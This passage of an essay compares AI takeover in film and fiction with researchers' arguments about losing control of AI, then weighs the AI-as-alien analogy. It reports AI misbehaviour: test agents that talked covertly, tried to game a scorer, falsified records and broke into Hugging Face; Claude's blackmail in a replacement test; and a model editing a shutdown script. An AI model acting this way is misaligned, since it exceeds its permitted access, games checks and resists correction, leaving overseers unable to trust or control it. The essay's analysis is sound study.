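The humans of *Battlestar Galactica* also behave badly. The crew of one warship sexually abuse a Cylon prisoner, and when the Cylons occupy a human settlement, the humans turn to suicide bombing. The survivors eventually ally with a faction of the Cylons. They also discover that an earlier people, themselves humanlike Cylons, had built robot slaves, which rose up and devastated their planet. To break the pattern, the survivors fly their fleet into the sun, settle on a new world without technology, and let the remaining metal Cylons leave in their own ship.

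Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023) begins with a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles that kills nearly a million people and seems to justify a war against AI. The United States sets out to destroy AI everywhere, while people in "New Asia" go on living peacefully with robots and humanlike "simulants". Joshua, a former American special forces soldier, has to find the enemy's new weapon, which turns out to be a simulant in the form of a small girl, Alphie. When someone asks her what she wants, she says she wants the robots to be free. A simulant soldier tells Joshua that human error caused the explosion and that the government blamed AI. Joshua dies helping Alphie destroy the space station from which the Americans bomb AI bases.

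The film opened in September 2023, when Hollywood's actors were on strike, partly over the use of AI. Los Angeles Times' *An AI nukes Hollywood in ‘The Creator.’* (2023) noted how much the film went against the mood at the time. The reviewer for We Are Movie Geeks (2023) found it disturbing and close to propaganda, because audiences cheered AI's victory over humankind without seeming to notice what they were cheering.

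That description exaggerates what happens in the film. Half the world's people are on the simulants' side, and the simulants say they want release from "slavery" and a peaceful life alongside humans, according to The Objective Standard's *The Creator, Directed by Gareth Edwards*. But the reviewer was right to notice the casting, because it is easy to support a weapon with the face of a six-year-old.

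### Robots as slaves

Edwards saw his robots as a metaphor rather than a position on AI. He told the radio reporter Mandalit del Barco that he began writing in 2018 and was using robots to represent people who are different, and the habit of fearing and rejecting them. He gave the same answer when an interviewer for the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences asked why the film was so positive about AI at such a time. Young had similar aims for *Extinction*. He told Kleinman that science fiction should comment on the present, and his model was *District 9* (2009), in which aliens live in a South African slum.

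Kanta Dihal, who with Stephen Cave sorted fiction about AI into hopes and fears, develops the historical side of this reading in *Enslaved Minds*. She argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it did so by making an exploited underclass work for them. Giving a machine a mind raises a serious moral problem that giving it muscles does not. If enslaved people were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too. Her examples are *R.U.R.*, Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels and Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), in which artificial humans with very short lives escape from forced labour and look for the man who designed them. She thinks such stories can also give readers a new way to consider human slavery.

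The Popular Science essay *Rise, O Machines* goes further, claiming that nearly all the robot stories people remember are slave revolts and that the others tend to disappoint. It compares the Cylons' attack to Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, in which enslaved people in Virginia killed dozens of white people, including children. The comparison is meant to explain the Cylons' violence, not to excuse it. The essay even includes HAL from *2001*, which it describes as a mind that discovers it is property and that its owners can switch it off.

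Some people also sided with the first robots. *R.U.R.* reached New York in October 1922, a few years after the Russian Revolution and a wave of strikes. Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, compared responses to the play in different newspapers and journals. Supporters of organised labour usually identified with the robots to some degree, while mainstream reviewers sided with the humans. Čapek himself did not support the revolt. In a letter that Higbie quotes, he worried that somebody might one day lead "the ignorant mass man" against the world and God. By the 1930s the robot had become mainly a symbol of the machinery that was putting people out of work. The responses Higbie compared came from people who wrote for a living, not from the ordinary audience, but they show that one play about a machine revolt could produce opposite sympathies in different people.

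If the robots stand for people, a viewer who sides with them may have learned something about slavery or prejudice but nothing about computers. *Extinction* and *The Creator* would then be poor evidence of what anyone, including their directors, thinks about AI. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) lists racism, colonialism, labour and love among the common subjects of stories about AI. Viewers can still take the stories literally, as the one who compared AI creations with "God created human beings" did with *Extinction*.

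### What the sympathetic stories leave out

These stories suggest that people lose control of AI by provoking it. The army in *Extinction* attacks because it fears a revolt, and so causes one. The governments in *The Second Renaissance* answer the machines' request to join the United Nations with a blockade and then nuclear weapons, starting a war that they lose. If fear and mistreatment are the cause, the remedy is peace or rights, and the Popular Science essay concludes that it could be as important to respect a true AI as to teach it respect. This might be good advice for dealing with a machine that could suffer and wanted to be left alone.

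The essay acknowledges that Skynet and Colossus do not fit the theory. Nobody mistreats Colossus, and its makers give it everything it needs, including control of the missiles. The essay calls these oppression stories with the roles reversed, in which the machine behaves like a plantation owner who thinks he knows what is best for his slaves. That may well describe Colossus, but then human cruelty did not start the trouble, and more respect would not have prevented it.

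The theory also makes it hard to tell a precaution from a crime. A responsible operator would switch off a computer that had started to behave dangerously, but if the computer is a person, switching it off is killing. The attack on the synthetics in *Extinction* is both a massacre and an attempt to shut down an AI before it gets out of control. Viewers can condemn it because they see that the synthetics were harmless. The officials who ordered it could not have been sure of that, and much of the evidence in the machines' favour comes from the machines. Viewers learn who started the war from Peter's recovered memories, and in *The Creator* a simulant says that AI did not bomb Los Angeles. Both films treat this testimony as true. Someone deciding whether to trust a real AI system would need better evidence than the system's own account.

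A real system could also be dangerous without any grievance, just by pursuing a goal that conflicted with what people wanted. In Paul Christiano's story, an agent posts malicious code and then creates a second agent to vouch for it. The story has no cruel owner and no demand for freedom, so it is hard to see what a peace offer would have contained.

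## How do takeovers on screen differ from the loss of control that researchers describe?

The agent in Christiano's story created a false ally because that helped get its code accepted. Researchers who expect people to lose control of AI mostly have this kind of behaviour in mind. Their argument starts with how companies train AI models and does not depend on anger or rebellion.

### The argument for loss of control

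Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its goals into it. They give it tasks, score the results automatically, and adjust the billions of numbers inside it so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. After enough rounds the model is good at scoring highly, and the developers hope this means it does what they want. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay by a critic of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that writes software, which the developers then test. A skilled model can also find a way to pass by editing the tests. If the scoring doesn't detect this, training rewards cheating as much as honest work.

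Even an unintended goal that seems harmless could give a model a reason to act against people, because some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Money, computing power and passwords are useful for nearly any goal too. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence" because systems with quite different goals end up pursuing the same means.

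Now suppose the system also knows that developers retrain models that misbehave in tests, and that retraining would replace its goal. It then has a reason to behave well while anyone is testing it and to act differently later. A safe model and a dangerous one would give the same test results, so developers might release the dangerous one believing it to be safe. If that model is also better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, the developers may be unable to stop it once they discover the mistake.

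Each step is open to dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the argument often rests on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal (quoted in the critical essay). He prefers a more moderate version, in which models could become dangerous for other reasons, such as learning from fiction how AIs are supposed to behave.

The gradual version of the argument doesn't require a scheming machine. In a hypothetical example, a bank uses AI to decide on loans. At first a loan officer checks every decision, but the AI makes fewer mistakes than she does and checking is expensive, so the bank soon checks one in a hundred. The officers who know how to judge a loan retire, and the bank doesn't replace them. Its rivals have done the same, so going back to human decisions would mean losing customers. The directors may not notice if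 the AI's decisions then drift away from what they want, and they can't run the bank without it.

If ministries, courts and armies do the same, people could lose control of a whole society without any system having planned it. Butler's professor expected something like this in 1872, and the Singapore Consensus includes it in its definition of loss of control. Amodei's objection does not apply to this version, which does not require any system to have a fixed goal. However, people can usually reverse each step when they take it, and companies do drop software that works poorly. The argument therefore holds only if many small, reversible decisions add up to a change that nobody can undo.

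### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

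The test measured how well agents could exploit known flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

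METR's investigators concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing the answers, which The Decoder had at first reported as their aim. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' work. Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back on ethical grounds, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

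Parts of this fit the argument for loss of control closely. The agents wanted a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted to know how skilled they were. Of the 100 agents, 66 also showed a general interest in getting passwords or shared computers, as instrumental convergence would predict. The evidence on concealment is more mixed. The agents worked hard to falsify their own records, but they did so to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

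The investigators did not study how training had produced this behaviour, so they could not confirm the first step of the argument. They also had too much material to read themselves and left much of it to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

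### Five differences from the films

Machines in films usually have a grievance against people. Čapek's robots resent their position, and Harlan in *Atlas* thinks humanity will ruin the Earth. In the researchers' argument, a system harms people because they have something it can use or might switch it off, and it may have no attitude to them at all. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents had a grievance against Hugging Face. They attacked it to look for something useful there.

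Many takeover stories also depend on a machine becoming conscious. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, and the nuclear war begins the same day. The researchers' argument applies equally to a machine that feels nothing, just as a chess program can trap an opponent's king without wanting anything the way a person does. Consciousness would matter a lot to how people should treat the machine, which is the subject of *Extinction*, but it would not make the machine any easier to stop. It is also hard to recognise from outside. When one of OpenAI's agents found the others' messages, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt any excitement.

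The third difference is that the Terminator has a body that people can see and shoot at, whereas researchers mostly worry about software. Software can run in many places at once and can do a lot by sending messages, moving money or persuading people to act for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without bodies. Some films, including *Colossus* and the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, also feature AI without a body, but even they tend to give the software a voice or a human agent.

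Takeovers on screen are generally sudden and obvious, as in *The Terminator*, where most of humanity dies in a nuclear war. A real one might be so quiet that people argued for years about whether it had happened. The bank's directors in the earlier example could not name the day they lost control. A fast takeover might be just as hard to see if the system hid its preparations. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May 2026, two months before the attack. Early on 11 July, agents found a first way in, and hundreds had joined the attack by that afternoon.

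The most important difference may be who wins. Humans come close to beating Skynet, and even the *Matrix* trilogy ends in a truce. Audiences like a fair fight, so the enemy needs a weakness. People would have no reason to expect an AI system much more capable than them to have a weakness they could find in time, which is why Christiano compared resistance to a private citizen taking on the US military.

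In July 2026 people still stopped the agents easily. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, before they had found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI says the agents broke into more of its own systems over the following days, and it later deactivated the model behind most of the agents. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the incident looks like a "deviation", or at worst a "bounded" loss of control.

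### What some film-makers got right

HAL and Colossus come much closer to the researchers' argument than Skynet does. In Clarke's version of *2001*, nobody meant HAL's conflicting orders to lead to murder, but killing the crew is one way to resolve the conflict. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position on a smaller scale, because their instructions allowed only one way to get a passing score, and that way did not exist for many of them.

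Colossus, which controls nuclear missiles, resists being disconnected for the same reason as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, because it could no longer do its job. It can't prevent war if someone disconnects it, so it punishes every attempt to interfere, without needing hatred or consciousness. The film also correctly shows the serious mistake happening early, when the government seals the computer off from human access. The robots in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* illustrate another part of the argument, because they follow their orders exactly and the result is unbearable.

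These writers may have reached such ideas because a machine with a reason for what it does makes a better character than one that is simply evil. Science-fiction stories often begin with the problem that researchers describe and then turn to a war.

### Fictional evidence and the good-story bias

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks even the better films are a bad place to start thinking about AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Hardly anyone believes these stories, but people cite them as if they were history, for example by pointing out that a clever AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

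Part of the trouble is that a novelist must settle every detail, while a forecaster can give odds for several possible outcomes. Yudkowsky parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero opens an airlock holding a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Readers remember the details a novelist chooses as a single package with a short name, such as "*The Matrix*".

Adding details to a story about losing control of AI can never make it more probable, because every future in which the full story comes true is also one in which people lose control. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of some AI system this century. If they do, there is a 20% chance that it is a military system. If it is, there is a 10% chance that it starts a nuclear war, and after that a 10% chance that it builds human-shaped robots to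 hunt the survivors. The chance of the whole story, roughly *The Terminator* without the time travel, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000.

Yet the full story can feel more likely than the bare statement, because each detail seems to support the next. A military computer would have missiles, and a machine that had started a war would try to finish it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect among professional forecasters in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, though both events together could not be more probable than the break in relations alone.

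Yudkowsky also makes the point in terms of information, where one bit of evidence halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to pick out, the first 98 bits leave four possibilities, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to get that far. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will put us in pods has singled out that scenario without first gathering the evidence. The question also leaves out most of what he thinks people should discuss, including how many different kinds of mind an AI could have and how much depends on choices made before anyone builds it.

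The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a related problem, which he called "good-story bias", in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no other civilization to replace it. That might be far more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He advised treating dull disasters as more likely than they feel and exciting ones as less likely. By that rule, viewers should give less weight to the robot army than they probably do, and more to the bank whose staff gradually forget how to lend.

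Neither writer measured anything. Bostrom begins with the word "suppose", and he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. Yudkowsky relies on his own conversations and on laboratory studies of priming, a field in which psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the best-known results. Both also argue that a film is no evidence that its events will happen, however plausible they look, and this logical point does not depend on those studies. Fiction can still raise a possibility for people to examine on other grounds, as *Erewhon* did for Turing. Yudkowsky is less convincing when he implies that this always does more harm than good.

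### Are the experts writing science fiction too?

Critics can turn the same reasoning against the researchers. The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027*, is a detailed narrative whose villain is an AI called Agent-4. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself while trying not to alarm the people who already suspect it. This would make a good film, so good-story bias ought to count against it. Yudkowsky, after warning against *The Matrix*, describes a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers", which is at least as dramatic. The general argument for loss of control also depends on several steps, and a reader who finds each one plausible may overestimate the probability that all of them hold.

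Laboratory evidence can also look like fiction. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It usually threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) noted that the designers had left it only two real options, blackmail or replacement. The journalist Benj Edwards argued in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* (2025) that reporters were presenting "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". He gave as another example an OpenAI model that edited a shutdown script to stay running.

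Researchers can reply that the argument still holds even if every name and date in *AI 2027* is wrong, because it rests on general claims about training and goals. This is fair, but it means that the scenario doesn't make the argument any more probable, and that readers persuaded by the story of Agent-4 were persuaded for the wrong reason. The tests are contrived, as car crash tests are, but they can still establish that a model is capable of blackmail. They can't show how often the model would try it in an ordinary office.

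The Hugging Face incident weakens the critics' case, because nobody scripted it and the victim was a real company. The critics still have a point, since the faulty tasks pushed the agents towards cheating. The two sides disagree less than the word "fiction" suggests. Edwards agrees with the researchers that AI could do harm without being "evil". He objects mainly to describing a badly designed system as a schemer.

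### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Language models learn from huge collections of text that include many takeover stories. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had traced Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). If that is right, takeover stories can affect AI systems directly, regardless of their effect on the public.

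*Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind the announcement, is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to act as an agent with access to a company's email. They think Claude therefore mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. They consider it "most likely" that the model had learned these expectations from science fiction.

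They then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents on the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. None of the stories was about blackmail. In the most successful version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the old science fiction from the training text, so they did not show that it had caused the blackmail. A more efficient remedy was to train on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text modelled on the tests themselves.

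*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have been imitating the many human blackmailers in its training text, such as an employee about to lose his job, or later training may have given it a weak drive to gain power. In the comments, one reader answered that a remedy need not be the reverse of the cause, so the success of the ethical advice does not count against Anthropic's explanation. Others thought the test's plot, with its conveniently discovered affair, practically invited blackmail.

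Tice and colleagues ran the more direct experiment. They trained four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, changing only what the text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then had all four models choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown, in thousands of imaginary situations. None of the invented documents were written for about a third of these situations.

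| Training text | Harmful choices, situations in the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added hostile text raised harmful choices by only six percentage points in situations that the documents covered, even with an average of nearly 2,800 documents per question. It made no difference in other situations. After further training of the kind companies use to make a model helpful and safe, the model trained on the hostile documents made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues found a lasting increase in harmful choices only when they added the hostile documents near the end of the first stage of training. Good examples had a much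 larger effect, and their benefit lasted through the later training.

Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that what people write about AI affects models. But the filter removed news and technical papers about AI risk along with novels, and the invented documents were a similar mixture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction. The models were also far weaker than commercial ones, and they only answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers could train each version only once, so it is hard to know how much of a six-point difference is due to chance.

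*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes how OpenAI repeated part of the experiment with larger models. One was trained on 230,000 of the hostile documents, and all of them were then trained in mathematics and coding, without safety training. Differences between the models persisted in multiple-choice questions and in chat, but did not carry over consistently to tests in which the models acted as agents. That gap is important because agents carried out both Claude's blackmail and the attack on Hugging Face.

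The critic of Anthropic would remove the most psychotic AI villains from training text but doubts that this would do much for a very capable system, which could work out that power is useful or learn it from the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The critic also objects to blaming fiction, much as Kitzinger objected when developers used science fiction as an excuse. Novelists had no idea that anyone would train machines on their books, and the companies choose the text they train their models on.

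## Why is AI compared with an alien invasion, and does the comparison hold?

People who warn about AI often describe it as a kind of alien, though few of them expect anything like *The War of the Worlds*. The best-known version of the comparison is an argument about preparing in advance, which began in a talk to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery.

### The message from the aliens

In November 2013, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in which he listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: we might all die in a catastrophe, learn to live forever, conquer the universe by travelling faster than light, be visited by a superior alien civilisation, or invent superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He chose AI because it could help people avoid catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light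 travel, if those are possible.

Russell then asked the audience to imagine that a superior civilisation had announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction, yet he described the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI as "underwhelming". In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell illustrates the contrast with an imaginary email exchange in which aliens warn the United Nations that they are coming and receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

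The argument reached many more people in 2014, when Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article titled *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent. The film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and they began by warning readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction. Near the end, they asked whether, if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, we would just answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought people were doing more or less that about AI, because hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was seriously studying its long-term risks.

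The aliens in this story do not invade. They announce when they will arrive but not what they want, so any threat comes from the reader's imagination, perhaps with help from films. Hawking did think aliens were dangerous, and Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls his 2010 warning that, judging by human history, a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us. But the argument also works for someone who expects the aliens to be friendly, since she could not be sure until they landed.

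### What the argument proves and what it assumes

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. If a much more capable civilisation were going to arrive within a few decades, people should start preparing now.
2. Superhuman AI is likely to arrive within a similar time.
3. AI resembles the aliens in the ways that make preparation necessary, because it would be very powerful and might not want what people want.

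It follows that people should start preparing for AI now.

Hardly anyone would deny that we should prepare if aliens sent a message that they would arrive at some distant date. We should prepare even if their arrival was far off and we didn't know what they would be like, so neither reason excuses doing nothing about AI. Anyone who would prepare for the aliens but not for AI has to name a relevant difference between them.

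The story provides no evidence for the other two premises. The aliens know when they will arrive, but AI researchers have to guess when superintelligent AI will. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Russell as calling its arrival "inherently unpredictable" and putting it about eighty years away, much later than his aliens. The reviewer took him to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem, a much milder response than pandemonium.

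Many expectations have become more urgent since then. In a 2023 *Time* profile by Henshall, Russell said that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying in October 2026 that "we only have a couple of years to adapt".

Doubts about the date do not defeat the argument. Suppose astronomers picked up a faint signal, and half of them thought it came from an approaching fleet while the rest thought it was interference. Governments would surely still act. Hinton, who thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity within a few decades, made a similar point when he said that you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had called Hinton's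 figure "not grounded on science". Even if Huang is right that nobody can calculate the chance, that is no reason to treat it as zero.

The bus comparison makes the decision look easier than it is. A passenger can usually wait for the next bus, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its benefits, which Hawking, Russell and their co-authors thought might include an end to war, disease and poverty. The comparison with aliens also leaves out these benefits. It gives people a reason to prepare but doesn't show them how much to spend or what to do.

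The complaint that humanity is out of the office is no longer accurate. In March 2023 Russell and more than 30,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he told Henshall that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of that month. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed another letter. They want a global organisation to write standards for containing models that can hack, and to log every failure. People now disagree mainly about whether such preparations are adequate.

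### Strange, clever or a rival

Speakers also use "alien" to describe what AI is like, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some people who compare AI with aliens mean that it thinks strangely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence" because it reaches decisions in ways unlike a human mind. The shoggoth meme, a joke that spread among AI researchers from the end of 2022, expresses a similar idea. It shows a language model as a shapeless monster with many eyes, holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents the model after it has learned from vast amounts of text, and the mask represents the later training that makes it polite. The meme borrows its monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which aliens create shoggoths as servants and the shoggoths rebel.

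People find it harder to predict a strange mind, which matters once they have put it in charge of something. But strangeness is not dangerous in itself, since an octopus has a very strange mind and could not take over the world.

Others who make the comparison mean that AI could be far faster and cleverer than people. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008), humans receive signals from beings who think extremely slowly and not very well, and realise that their own world is a simulation on those beings' computer. From a few images, the humans work out a great deal about the physics of the world outside, and they eventually trick its inhabitants into helping them take over. The humans are in the position of an AI sealed inside a computer, and the reader takes their side, as viewers of *Extinction* take the side of Peter's family. Yudkowsky wanted to show that such a mind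 could do a great deal with very little information, and that sealing it inside a computer might do little to protect the computer's owners.

Hinton made a related point about persuasion without using aliens. Heren reports that he told the radio station LBC it would not be hard to get a group of three-year-olds to cede power to you, since you could promise them free candy for a week. Both examples help people imagine a large gap in intelligence, but they assume the gap from the start. Yudkowsky's humans also have an enormous amount of time to think between signals. A real AI that thought just as fast would still have to wait for a slow experiment to finish, and it might learn less from a few images than Yudkowsky's humans do.

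The comparison is closest to an invasion story when it means that AI will be a rival population. Hinton has given lectures called *Living with Alien Beings* and *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026), the latter at MIT in May. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he says that people are not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to "share the planet with a super-intelligent AI", and that it could easily get rid of us if it saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted. According to the interview newsletter Keen On's summary of his view, people should be as worried as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope.

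Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe superhuman AI as a rival in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current training methods would give such an AI aims that nobody chose, and that it would take over the resources people need to live, though it would not hate them.

Hinton's word "beings" also reflects his view of what AIs might be like, as *Living with Alien Beings* disputes the idea that they cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the argument for loss of control does not require AIs to have any of these. Someone who thinks Hinton is wrong about machines' inner lives can therefore still accept his warning about competing with them.

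### People build AI

Unlike an alien invasion, the arrival of AI depends on human decisions. Russell acknowledged this in his original talk, calling AI "something over which we have some say". If anything, this strengthens the case for preparing, because people have more options than they would have against invading aliens. They can design AI systems differently, delay them or decide not to build them. Hinton proposes, in Keen On's summary, engineering strong maternal instincts into AI systems, since mothers are the only example we have of powerful beings who care for weaker ones.

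The difference weakens the comparison's sense of inevitability. People who hear that aliens are on their way naturally think about how to receive them, not about whether they should come. Russell replies that the choice is less free than it looks. He calculated in 2022 that using AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion, nearly 180 times the world's yearly output at the time. He wrote that with incentives of that size, the momentum "appears unstoppable".

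That is a prediction about how people will behave, though, and they could prove it wrong. According to Kennedy, Anthropic argues that it should continue in case China gets there first, but Hinton is not convinced. If every developer continues because it expects the others to, AI development is driven partly by the belief that nobody can stop it. Even Huang, who dismisses Hinton's predictions, said in September 2026 that AI laboratories that lack control should not ship their products. The BBC serial *A for Andromeda*, in which a government builds the aliens' computer for its own advantage, fits this situation better than any story about an alien fleet.

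### AI learns from human writing

Wells's Martians knew nothing of human culture and had no interest in it. Language models, by contrast, have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of the arguments about how to treat other people, so it seems odd to call them alien.

In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton said it was as if aliens had landed and we hadn't quite noticed "because they speak very good English". He thinks the fluency is misleading, because a model can write like a person without working like one inside. It can also know what people value without sharing those values, just as a confidence trickster understands his victim's hopes. Aliens would have to study us before they could manipulate us, whereas an AI trained on our books and emails has a head start.

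The objection still counts against the idea that AI thinks in an utterly foreign way. When one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were joining in, it was reasoning much as a dishonest student might. Developers can also use the resemblance. Tice and colleagues made a small model choose harmful actions far less often by adding text about well-behaved AI. But AI's human origins are little reassurance if it becomes a rival. Wells modelled his Martians on European colonists, who had much in common with the people they conquered.

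### AI arrives by degrees

An alien fleet would land on a particular day, but Russell himself rejects the idea of a single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence", because a machine can be far ahead of people at one skill and far behind at another. His examples are a search engine, which has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program, which has the opposite strengths. He argues that by the time one system has all the skills, it will already be well beyond people in many of them.

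A gradual arrival gives people time to learn from small failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, investigators could study what had happened. An alien invasion would be unlikely to begin with weak attacks that people could learn from in the same way.

AI's arrival lacks the shock that makes the alien message forceful, because nobody can name a deadline for being ready and each new ability soon seems ordinary. Hinton recalled that a few years ago people dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to one another as science fiction, and said that "it's all happened."

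AI progress has been gradual so far, but it may not stay that way. Hawking, Russell and their co-authors thought an "explosive transition" was possible if machines began improving their own design, and Hinton told Kennedy that AI systems able to develop their successors without human help are now close. If he is right, the last stage of AI's arrival could be as abrupt as an alien landing, after people had long been used to nothing terrible happening.

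Gradual change could also leave people dependent on machines, as in Forster's *The Machine Stops*, an outcome that has no equivalent in an invasion. Russell adds that the machines might even agree that this dependence was bad for us and offer to stand back, but that people might design them to keep helping because exertion is tiring.

### Who sent for them?

Comparing AI with an alien invasion obscures the fact that AI comes from companies that have shareholders and can be sued. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) objects to any description of AI as an independent agent, on the grounds that it diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that build, buy and use these systems for their own purposes. Calling AI an alien invader would be an extreme case, because it suggests that everyone on Earth is on the same side, including the firms that sell AI.

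Rehak bases this partly on the claim that AI systems have no intentions and no internal picture of their situation, so whatever they do results from design decisions, chance or error. This claim was already disputed when he published it, and it is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, in which many agents noted that they were going beyond their task. But his conclusion does not depend on it, because people can be responsible for what an AI system does even if the system has intentions, just as an owner is responsible when their dog chooses to bite a visitor.

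People who compare AI with aliens can fairly reply that they usually hold the companies responsible too. Hinton wants to slow development down, and the open letter he signed asks for standards that AI companies would have to meet. The greater danger is that audiences will remember the aliens and forget the standards. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that one of the main difficulties that lead people to adopt a particular frame is deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. People who see AI as a tool will look for whoever is using it, while those who see it as a being may blame the AI itself.

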